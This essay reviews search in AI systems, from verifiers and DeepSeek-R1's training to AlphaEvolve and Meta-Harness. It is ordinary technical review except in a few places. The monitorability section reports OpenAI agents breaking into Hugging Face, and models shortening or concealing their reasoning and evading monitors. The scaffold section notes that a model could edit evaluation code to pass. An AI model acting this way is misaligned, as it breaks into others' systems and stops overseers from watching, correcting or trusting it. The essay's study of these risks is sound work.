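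Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, bases a design on the gap between proposing and checking. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that language models cannot plan by themselves but are good at suggesting plans. In this design, a language model drafts a plan and several external critics each check a different aspect of it. For a travel plan, one critic might check the budget and another the connections. The critics' objections go into the model's next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the plan passes. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati recommends that the critic use an explicit model of the task, so that it can certify the final plan as correct.

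Kambhampati also explains some reports that language models can plan unaided. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), he argues that some of these tests used tasks whose parts hardly interfere with each other, and that in others a person kept prompting until the plan looked acceptable and so acted as the verifier. Both of his papers came out before reasoning models, and their claim that language models cannot plan may no longer hold. The case for an external check does not depend on that claim, because even a model that got 95% of plans right would need something to catch the other 5%.

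The certificate is only as reliable as the critic's model of the task. If the critic's timetable includes a train that no longer runs, it will certify a plan that fails. Stroebl and colleagues therefore classify a travel planner with fixed constraints and critic agents as having an imperfect verifier. In 2001, Sutton made the same complaint about planning systems. Their builders entered the result of every action by hand, but nobody can enter in advance whether Leslie will be in her office when someone brings her a bagel. Kambhampati's design makes plans more reliable by using knowledge that Sutton wanted systems to acquire and check for themselves.

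**Verifiers can be learned.** TD-Gammon learned to score positions from the results of its games, and AlphaGo Zero later did the same in Go. Math-Shepherd extends the idea to reasoning. It scores each step by having a model continue from that step several times and counting how often it reaches the known answer. People still supplied the rules of backgammon and the answers to the maths problems, but they did not judge which positions or steps were good.

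Learned verifiers also improve with scale, as Sutton would expect. Gao and colleagues got better results from larger reward models trained on more data. But a reward model that learns from human ratings can at best learn what people approve of. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. With more compute, a reward model would predict those raters' approval more accurately but still score the trick as a success.

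## Search that the model learns to do in its own reasoning

In repeated sampling and tree search, a program outside the language model decides how many candidates to generate and which to keep. A reasoning model can do some of this inside a single chain of thought, where it may try an approach, check it, and abandon it for another. The model learns to do this through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, without anyone writing rules for the search.

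OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that the first convincing results came from a project called "RLSlow" in mid-2023. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method much more fully when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

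### Rewarding only the final answer

The training repeats a short cycle:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code on tests, and gives it a score.
3. The program compares each score with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the better answers more probable, including their chains of thought, and the worse ones less probable.

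Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 answers to each question. They turned the score r of each answer into an "advantage":

A = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on the model. To keep the training stable, Guo and colleagues limited how much a single update could change the model's probabilities and penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

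If all 16 answers get the same score, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 28% chance of getting at least one right answer out of 16. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. In DeepSeek's early trials with two smaller models, the answers became longer and more repetitive but no more accurate.

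The score depends only on the final answer. A chain of thought that makes a mistake and recovers scores as much as one that never went wrong, while one that sticks to the mistake scores nothing. If checking a step makes a right answer more likely, training should make checking more common. But a useless detour in a successful answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem, which may partly explain why R1 sometimes reasons far too long about simple questions.

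### How DeepSeek's model improved

Guo and colleagues first trained a model called R1-Zero without examples prepared to teach it how to reason. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, and the reward depended on the answer and the format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model produced about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, its accuracy with one answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

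Its answers to the training questions also grew steadily longer. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. This is better evidence that the extra text helped than a gradual rise in both would be, although a parallel run with the old limit would have been a cleaner test.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had also tried building the search by hand. They had a model divide its answers into marked steps, then used Monte Carlo tree search with a value function to decide which steps to extend. They trained both the model and the value function on the results, hoping to repeat AlphaGo's success. But a text can continue in many more ways than a board game, and when they limited how far the search could expand each point, it could get stuck on a poor solution. They also found it hard to train a value function to judge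 unfinished reasoning. Tree search could still improve answers if the value function was already trained, but they could not get the model to keep improving through repeated search and training.

DeepSeek's other attempt used a reward model to score individual steps. It is often unclear where one step of reasoning ends and the next begins, or whether a step is correct before the problem is solved. Human labels are too expensive to collect at scale, and labels from a model may be poor. The model in training could also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Step scores helped rank finished answers, but in DeepSeek's large-scale training the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

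This is the best evidence so far that hand-built search can lose to learned search. The same company tried both, and learned search, the simpler method, produced one of the strongest reasoning models of its time. The model learned when to check a step or change its approach without being told, which is very close to Sutton's demand that designers build in only the means of discovery.

The next stage of the project supports Sutton's view too. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so Guo and colleagues trained a new version on thousands of examples of more natural, conversational reasoning. This version scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. They attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Further reinforcement learning and other training brought the final model, R1, to 79.8%.

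The comparison with tree search has limits. Guo and colleagues give no scores for their failed attempts and warn that the failures do not show the methods cannot work. Wei and colleagues list several systems that successfully trained language models on the results of tree search, and report gains of 10–40% from tree search in fields such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, calls the success of the earlier tree-search attempts "modest".

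Search outside the model's own reasoning still improved R1. A majority vote raised its AIME accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, and for 90.0% of the problems at least one of 64 answers was right. A single chain of thought can get stuck on a bad idea that a fresh attempt may avoid.

R1-Zero's base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked solutions, so R1-Zero did not discover reasoning from nothing. Some of the web pages in the training data also contained answers from OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from a reasoning model, Guo and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, while the ordinary version scored 7.9%. Copying from o1 is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have learned from people's worked solutions.

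The method also depends on a fast, reliable verifier. Running tests on real software takes so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. R1 solved 49.2% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, not much more than the 42.0% solved by DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model without this reasoning training. The gap was much larger on the AIME, where R1 scored 79.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%.

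### Whether one long text is a search

Guo and colleagues call what R1 does "in-context search". The model is searching when it tries to factor an equation, finds that this doesn't work and substitutes a variable instead, because it has generated two candidates and compared them. But multiplying two long numbers digit by digit is just calculation, however many tokens it takes, so the length of a chain of thought doesn't measure how much searching the model did.

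Even when a chain of thought contains a search, it doesn't track visit counts and average values as AlphaGo Zero does. The model can go back to an idea it dropped, but no rule makes it do so. Failed attempts also stay in the text, where they may help the model avoid repeating a mistake or lead it to make the same mistake again.

The reward also has a different role. In tree search, as Wei and colleagues point out, it guides the search on the current problem. R1 gets a reward only during training, so when it answers a user's question, it has to evaluate its own progress.

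DeepSeek's evidence that the model learned to backtrack comes from watching what it wrote. During training, R1-Zero used more words associated with reflection, with a sudden increase in "wait". In an example that Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment", the model had to solve

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squared both sides twice and got a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation. The example shows the model starting again rather than catching a mistake, because the algebra shown before the interruption is correct and the new attempt begins with the same step.

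Counting such restarts doesn't measure how often they correct an answer that would have been wrong. A better experiment would compare the trained model with a version that can't restart but has the same token limit. Models that revised their finished answers had mixed success in experiments by Snell, Gu and their colleagues. Learned backtracking probably explains some of R1's success, but it is unclear how much.

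### How much comes from training and how much from length

R1 uses much more compute per answer than a model that replies directly. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Sixteen GPT-4o answers use about 11,400 tokens, more than one R1 answer, but a vote among them hardly improved the result. R1 also wrote more on harder problems, from under 7,000 tokens on simple ones to over 18,000 on the hardest. So search within the chain of thought may use as much compute as an outside loop.

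In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies how AI scales, divided the improvement into two parts. If S(m, L) is the score of model m with a chain of thought of length L, the total gain is

[S(trained, short) − S(base, short)] + [S(trained, long) − S(trained, short)]

The first part is the gain from training at a fixed length, and the second is the gain from letting the trained model write more. In Ord's example, the chains became about 30 times longer, and the extra length accounted for much more of the gain than training did. He roughly estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but an answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much every time someone uses the model.

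Ord then used OpenAI's charts for o1 to compare the returns from inference-time compute and reinforcement learning compute. A hundred times more inference-time compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. He estimated that ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about as much as three times as much inference. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so he worked from the spacing of the charts. Ord concluded that the most important effect of reinforcement learning may be that it lets models make good use of longer reasoning.

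His division is useful for working out costs, but it can understate the role of training. Suppose a model had these scores:

| | Short reasoning | Reasoning 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 18% |
| After training | 30% | 75% |

In this invented example, Ord's formula attributes 15 points of the gain to training and 45 to length. If we lengthen the reasoning first and train the model afterwards, length accounts for 3 points and training for 57, because most of the gain requires both. The small gain from length alone matches Epoch AI's description of older models such as the original GPT-4, which improved little when told to think longer. Ord accepts that training made the longer chains useful, so this is more a caution about interpreting his result than an objection to it.

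Ord had argued earlier that developers might move compute from building models to running them for customers. Epoch AI had replied that it expected the two uses to stay roughly in balance, as they had after similar innovations. Longer reasoning makes it worthwhile to use more compute on each customer's answer, but the answers can also serve as training data, which gives developers a reason to use more compute on the next model. Epoch called this a guess because there was little data on reasoning models at the time.

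Ord also assumed that progress had stalled in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI has since published figures on how well its base models predict unseen text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a large improvement starting with GPT-5.3. This supports Ord's description of the period before he wrote but not his expectation that pretraining would add little afterwards. Ord suspects that the pattern in the figures may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

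### Turning solved problems into training data

When a reasoning model solves a problem, its chain of thought can become a worked example for another model. Guo and colleagues used R1 to produce 800,000 training samples and trained smaller models to reproduce them, without any reinforcement learning. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. They also compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning, using the same 32-billion-parameter base model:

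| Training method | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 57.2% |

The smaller model learned more by copying the results of R1's search than by doing its own. The distilled models still needed search, though, and they learned to write long chains of thought as well. They also benefited from outside search. With a vote over 64 answers, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters improved from 55.5% to 83.3%, which is higher than R1 scored with a single answer.

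Later models can need less reasoning for the same result. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on software repairs and on a set of difficult science questions. More reinforcement learning may explain this, whether or not OpenAI also used distillation. Epoch AI gives an example that points more directly to distillation. The version of Grok-3 without long reasoning did well on the 2025 AIME, which suggests that its makers had trained it on the output of reasoning models.

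Search may therefore shrink on familiar tasks, but new problems still need it because a developer can't distil a solution that no model or person has found. Guo and colleagues expect that going beyond human ability will take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, even though distillation takes less compute. A company that gives each new model the same bookkeeping could see the answers get shorter, while a mathematician who gives each one a harder problem may never see that happen.

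### Reading the search afterwards

When a search loop runs outside the model, it can record every candidate. A program that tests 50 repairs to a bug, for example, can log each repair, the tests it failed and why the program chose the winner. If the model compares the repairs within its own reasoning, the chain of thought is the main readable record, and it may be incomplete. It can also be hard to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

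These records can help investigators when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, led an investigation of the attack. He said the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

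In March 2026, OpenAI was still optimistic about monitoring. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, it reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. Such models should find it hard to hide a plan from someone reading their reasoning.

Six months later, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In one test, according to Infobae, the model wrote a shorter chain of thought when told it was being monitored. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that OpenAI also said Astra was more likely to deliberately conceal or disguise its reasoning, though it could not yet do so consistently on more complicated problems.

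A study that OpenAI published in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), suggests why this is happening. Pachocki and colleagues looked at how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control one when they write it. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second, so the methods that teach a model to search in its own reasoning may also make that search harder to follow. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

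Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that a recent change to OpenAI's architecture lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token of its reasoning. Some of the work that a model used to write out could then happen inside the network, where people can't read it directly. Search, which had already moved from an outside program into the chain of thought, would then move partly out of the text.

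A model's greater control over its chain of thought doesn't prove that it is hiding anything. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor. However, OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading a monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Developers have some control over how easy a model is to monitor. Inc. Russia also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more compute. A company that has to explain its system's decisions might accept the extra compute, or it might keep an outside loop for its log even after the loop has stopped improving the answers.

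## Loops that propose, test and revise

A model can't find out how fast a program runs by reasoning about it, so several systems put a model in a loop where it proposes a change, a computer tests the change, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. Later attempts can then build on earlier ones, whereas repeated sampling starts from scratch each time.

### The common loop

In simplified form, with a note on where each line comes from:

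```
state = starting version                     [a person supplies it]
repeat until the budget ends:                [a person sets the budget]
    context = state and past results         [general]
    change  = model's proposal               [general]
    result  = run the changed version        [a person supplies a place to run it]
    score   = evaluate the result            [a person supplies the evaluator]
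    keep or discard the changed version      [general]
return the best version                      [general]
```

The general parts of the loop can stay the same whether the task is to speed up a program or to pack circles into a square. The evaluator has to change with the task, and it has all the weaknesses of verifiers.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve to search for new algorithms. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user provides: a complete program, however crude, with marks around the parts that may change, and a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. If the aim is to find the largest graph with some property, the function has the program build a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

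1. It picks a parent program from its store, and some other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has added.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the user's scoring function on the new program.
5. It puts the new program and its scores in the store.

If the system always picked the highest-scoring parent, its programs would soon all look alike. The store draws on two older ideas to prevent this. It keeps the best program of each kind, even kinds that score poorly, and it lets separate groups of programs, called islands, develop mostly on their own.

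AlphaEvolve used two of Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. It also saved compute by testing new programs in stages, running the more compute-intensive tests only on programs that did well on the earlier ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The saving grows with size, because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones and apply the method again at each level. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, this gives five levels and about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each solution to whole or half numbers so that approximate methods could not pass.

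Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. For many of these problems, it evolved search programs, each of which received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The early programs were good at making large gains from a crude start and the later ones at fine adjustments, a division of work that the researchers had not specified.

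Novikov and colleagues give only rough compute figures. A run needs thousands of samples from the language models, and evaluating each new program can take around 100 compute-hours. At that rate, evaluating a thousand programs would take 100,000 compute-hours, although testing in stages should reduce this considerably. In such a run, evaluation could easily use more compute than the language models.

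An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, worked on a similar principle but needed millions of samples, evolved only 10 to 20 lines of code, and gained nothing from a larger language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and does better with better models. The two systems differ in too many ways to say how much of the improvement over FunSearch comes from the models. Still, this pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if better models made the loop unnecessary.

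Other groups can build such a loop too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published scores, so the two systems did not necessarily have the same compute.

A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed practical uses. In two days, the system found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. FM Logistic used it to make its routes 10.4% more efficient. DeepMind chose these examples, and Google sells access to the system, so the examples show where the loop has worked but not how often it fails.

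### Autoresearch

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a much simpler loop called autoresearch, which Vivek Haldar describes in his blog post *Meta-Harness*. A coding agent edits a program that trains a small language model, and may change the architecture, the optimiser or anything else. The program then trains the model and measures its performance. If performance improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the last good version and tries something else. The loop can run overnight unattended. Haldar gives no figures for how much the model improved.

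This is greedy hill-climbing, a search that only moves to a better version. Suppose the training program has an error of 3.00. A new optimiser alone raises it to 3.05 and a lower learning rate alone raises it to 3.02, but both together reduce it to 2.90. A greedy loop that tries the two changes separately will reject both. AlphaEvolve could keep the version with the new optimiser in its store and lower the learning rate later. The agent in autoresearch would have to make both changes in one edit, which a good model might well do.

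Haldar thinks autoresearch works because it has one clear number to improve. That number is the only information the loop gets about a failed attempt, and it doesn't show, for example, whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake in the code.

### Recursive Language Models

In the third system, a model writes code that can call the model itself. Zhang's essay on scaffolds mentioned this design, and *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes it in full. It is meant for prompts that are too long for a model to read at once, or to read well. The prompt goes into a variable in a Python session, and at first the model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code, the session runs it, and the model sees a shortened version of the output before writing more. The loop stops when the code stores a final answer.

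Suppose the prompt contains 1,000 customer reviews and the user asks how many complain about late delivery. The model can write a few lines of code that send each review to a fresh copy of the model with that question, then count the answers. If the user asks which pairs of reviews contradict each other, the model can write a loop that checks all 499,500 pairs, which is far more requests than it could write out individually.

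Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the inner calls. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions about a collection of 1,000 documents, and CodeQA about large software projects. In OOLONG, the answer depends on nearly every line of the prompt, and in OOLONG-Pairs on nearly every pair of entries. The scores, with the average cost of each question, were:

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | CodeQA | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
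|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 24.0 ($0.13) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 70.5 ($0.57) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Code session without self-calls | 88.0 ($0.44) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| One level of self-calls | 91.3 ($0.99) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Up to three levels | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.15) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

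On BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the prompt, and self-calls added little. With the text in a file, OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 and 64.0, slightly better than one level of self-calls on both. Self-calls made a real difference on the two OOLONG tests. OpenCode scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, even with the text in a file. But OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions and OOLONG has 50, so the two-point difference on OOLONG between one and three levels of self-calls may come from a single question.

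More recursion can also make results worse. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of self-calls improved accuracy on complex tasks, but a second level reduced it. Using the method for simple retrieval also reduced accuracy. In one example, the running time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Zhang and colleagues had seen no such loss of accuracy with GPT-5 at two levels on OOLONG, so the useful depth probably depends on the model.

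In this loop, the model uses its code's printed output to decide whether the answer is finished. Having no separate evaluator makes the design easy to apply to new tasks but leaves it without an outside check. The loop also needs a capable model. The small Qwen3-8B did badly in it until Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the session. The training raised its scores by a median of 28%, though it still needed the session afterward.

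### Simulating an action and taking it

Failed attempts do little harm in these loops. If AlphaEvolve writes a bad scheduling program, the program gets a low score and no jobs are delayed. Autoresearch can instantly restore the previous version of its code. An agent that pays the wrong supplier can't undo the mistake that way, even though the payment is also made through software.

Noam Brown told Latent Space that a robot can't undo a movement that breaks something, but it could simulate the movement first, see the breakage and do something else. He likewise distinguishes checking a chess move with a tool from making an illegal move, getting an error message and trying another.

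The risk of real trials grows with their number, just as coverage does. If each trial has a 1% chance of breaking the robot, the chance of at least one breakage is 63% after 100 independent trials and almost 100% after 1,000. Running thousands of trials, as AlphaEvolve routinely does, would require many robots or a much lower chance of breakage per trial.

Real trials are also slow. Brown did a master's degree in robotics and decided he didn't want to work on robots, because hardware research takes so much longer than software research. He gives drug discovery as another example, since it takes a long time to find out whether a drug extends life. Extra computers help only with trials that can run in parallel. AlphaEvolve's changes to the matrix program took 15 mutations. If each mutation had needed a one-year trial before the next could start, the sequence would have taken 15 years, no matter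 how many other trials were running.

An accurate simulator removes both problems. A delivery company can calculate the length of a route without driving it. A program can also check some physical designs. AlphaEvolve, for example, simplified a chip circuit whose function had to stay the same. But Brown doubts that anyone has a perfect simulator of human biology, and a long search in an imperfect one may find plans that work only because of the simulator's errors. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope. For such tasks, a system could still use a model to choose a few promising experiments, but real experiments would be too expensive to run on mere guesses.

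### Searching for a better scaffold

A scaffold is itself a program, so a loop can try to improve it. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the aim as finding the scaffold H that gives the highest average score:

H* = argmax over H of E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task, τ is the record of the language model working on x inside H, and r is the score. The model never changes, so any improvement has to come from the code around it.

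People already run this loop by hand. Haldar spent days running a benchmark on his own scaffold, asking Claude Code to analyse the failures, changing the scaffold and running the benchmark again, and he later regretted not automating the cycle. Meta-Harness automates it, using Claude Code with Opus 4.6 as the proposer. The proposer has access to the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold. It chooses which files to read, works out what went wrong and writes a new version. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours.

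In the first test, the model sorted texts into categories after seeing labelled examples. Meta-Harness found a scaffold with an average accuracy of 48.6% on three datasets, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-made one, while giving the model less than a quarter as much text. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the datasets, on criminal charges and on diseases. On the third, about chemical reactions, the new scaffold was two points worse. It also had the highest average accuracy on nine datasets not used in the search, with 73.1% against 70.2%, so its advantage was not limited to the datasets it was developed on.

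In the second test, the scaffold picked solved problems to show a model that was working on olympiad mathematics. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, compared with showing no solved problems. The search had used only one of those models. But an ordinary keyword search came within 1.3 points of the scaffold.

The third result is the weakest evidence, though it sounds the most impressive. TerminalBench-2 is a set of 89 long command-line tasks for agents. With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two scaffolds the search started from, which was made by hand. The difference is about one and a half tasks. Another hand-made agent had reported 81.8%, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that from its public code. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness beat the best reported rival by about two tasks. The search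 also used the same 89 tasks as the final test, which Lee and colleagues defend as normal practice on that benchmark. They checked the code for answers to particular tasks, but a scaffold can fit a set of tasks too closely without containing any answers.

They also tested what the proposer needs to see. These are the accuracies of the scaffolds it proposed for sorting texts, measured on the examples used in the search:

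| What the proposer could read, besides earlier code | Median scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

When the proposer had full logs, even its median scaffold was better than the best one from either of the other conditions. From a log, the proposer may learn that a failed scaffold discarded a useful example ten steps earlier. It can't learn this from a score, and the summaries apparently left out such details.

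Reading all those logs takes compute, though. Lee and colleagues gave Meta-Harness and the competing methods the same number of scaffold evaluations, which they say use the most compute. But they did not give the competing methods the same amount of text to read, so the comparison is not fully matched for compute.

### VeRO's less favourable result

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, reported more modest results. It had coding agents improve other agents in 105 runs on five benchmarks, with eight full evaluations allowed per run. The coding agent could read detailed logs and change anything in the other agent's code, including its prompts, tools and order of steps.

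On three benchmarks that depend heavily on tools, the best setups raised scores by about 8–9% on average. On two sets of reasoning questions, in science and mathematics, almost nothing helped. Ursekar and colleagues conclude that coding agents can add and refine tools but can't yet improve the model's internal reasoning. This fits the record of reasoning models, which gained their skill through training.

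The agents also explored very little. They nearly always started by rewriting the prompt and were much less likely to change the program's structure. On the tool tasks, the best version usually appeared in the first half of the run. That is a poor result if a component is judged by whether its benefit grows with compute, although eight evaluations is a small budget. Meta-Harness matched the best rival method's final result after only four evaluations, then gained more than ten points over the rest of its run.

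The improvements also did not carry over well when a different model ran the improved agent. This seems to conflict with the mathematics result from Meta-Harness, where one scaffold helped five models. The kind of change may explain the difference, since a good worked example could help almost any model, whereas the best wording of a prompt may depend on the model. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

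The proposers also differed. Ursekar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, while Lee and colleagues used the newer Opus 4.6 and believe their method became practical only when coding agents improved around early 2026. But a stronger model was not always a better optimiser in VeRO, where Sonnet beat the larger Opus on a customer-service benchmark. The surrounding tools mattered more, since Claude Code improved agents by an average of 3% without VeRO's logs and version control and 8% with them.

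### Whether the methods now do the searching

These loops largely meet Sutton's demand that our methods do the searching. People still define what counts as a good matrix algorithm or a good rule for choosing examples, but the system now searches for one.

Defining a good solution can still take expert work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator. For mathematical problems, the evaluator can be a very short function. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, reports that experts spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only after seeing the system's output. The experts therefore did some of the search themselves, revising the problem statement rather than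 the solution.

People's ideas also shaped some of the starting points. Meta-Harness began with the best hand-made scaffolds, and its results show that it can improve on them but don't show that it could have done without them. Novikov and colleagues started most of their matrix searches from a simple program, but for some sizes they got better results by adding their own ideas. On the 50 or so mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve always began with a simple or random construction. That is stronger evidence for Sutton's view, although the language model had learned from what mathematicians have written.

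The design of the loop also contains human knowledge. AlphaEvolve uses hand-written rules to choose parents from its store, while Meta-Harness leaves that choice to the agent. Meta-Harness did much better than OpenEvolve, an open-source program in the style of AlphaEvolve, but the ablation (the comparison with parts of the input removed) suggests that the advantage came from the logs, rather than from the bitter lesson applying to the design of the loop. When the Meta-Harness proposer had only scores and code, its best scaffold reached 41.3%, slightly below OpenEvolve's 43.3%, so removing the rules did not help by itself. A loop with hand-written rules might also benefit from the logs.

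A system can also train the model and change the scaffold together. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold, without a stronger model to propose the edits. The model performed about as well as Meta-Harness at classifying texts. This approach combines Sutton's two methods, since the system searches over code and learns from the results.

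Some parts of the loop have to be off limits to the model doing the search. VeRO blocks the coding agent's access to the final test questions and uses code to enforce the limit on evaluations. The instructions for Meta-Harness list the files that the proposer may not change. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* gives the model more freedom than either by letting it repair evaluation code as well. The model could then raise its score by making the test easier, so whoever runs the loop needs a separate test that the model can't edit.

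## What happened to scaffolds as models improved

Researchers can measure how much a scaffold matters for one model by changing only the scaffold. They can also measure how much better one model is than another when both use the same scaffold. Neither comparison alone can show whether scaffolds lose their value as models improve.

*ReCreate* (2026) is an example of the first kind. It compares five hand-made scaffolds using the same model. The model solved 147 software issues with the best scaffold and 184 with at least one scaffold, but only 52 with every one. The paper treats the extra 37 issues as ability that the best scaffold left unused. But testing five scaffolds also gave the model five attempts at each issue. In Bradley Brown and colleagues' experiments, five attempts with the same scaffold nearly doubled a DeepSeek model's score, so some of the 37 issues may only have needed another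 try.

A leaderboard run by SWE-bench is of the second kind. It tests every model in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that lets the model run shell commands in a loop. A higher score there means a better model, at least with this little help, but doesn't show how much the model would gain from a more elaborate scaffold. Finding out whether a scaffold's benefit is shrinking requires testing at least two models with the same two scaffolds.

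### Minimal and elaborate coding scaffolds

Published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, happen to provide all four combinations for two open-source scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The scores for the older model come from *Satori-SWE* (2025), and Wong, Qi and colleagues (2025) give those for the newer one in *Confucius Code Agent*:

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Gap | Share of SWE-agent's failures removed |
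|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.0% | 19.4 points | 29% |
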